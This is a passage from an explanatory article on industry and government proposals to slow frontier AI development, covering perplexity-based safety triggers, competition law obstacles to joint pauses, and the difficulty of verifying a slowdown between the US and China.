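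That test doesn't exist yet. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and OpenAI's 30 November post, which contains its pledge on superintelligence, also puts monitorability first. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports Reuters's finding that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

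Perplexity could still be useful as one of several triggers. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, thought it much better than a limit on computing power alone, because laboratories now gain so much from using their chips more efficiently. If a model crossed a limit on any one of perplexity, computing power or performance on difficult tasks, the developer would have to stop and produce its safety evidence. A laboratory would find it harder to avoid all three triggers than to avoid one.

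### Competition law and rivals abroad

A joint promise to slow down could break American competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A shared delay in building better models might count as such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society said that the ban protected public safety. Amodei may have been referring partly to competition law when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

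Laboratories have safer options. Each can slow down by itself, and developing safety tests together is probably easier than agreeing on release dates. Congress could also protect a narrow safety agreement from competition law, or make an agreement unnecessary by requiring every company to wait. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI all backed Amodei's call within a day. Some of them might therefore welcome a law that also bound their rivals.

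An American law wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories, though. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, criticises Anthropic's June proposal for an international slowdown because it didn't mention China. He thinks a pause would be unenforceable unless governments monitored the supply of AI chips, and he quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

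Governments have shown little interest in slowing down together. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help after an accident, but it doesn't let either side check whether the other has slowed down.

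American laboratories could still delay somewhat without losing their lead over China. Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if China kept its pace. He would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of American models. These measures might make a few such delays possible, but they also give China a reason to see pacing as a way to keep it behind. A slowdown that lasted years would need China's agreement and some way to verify it.
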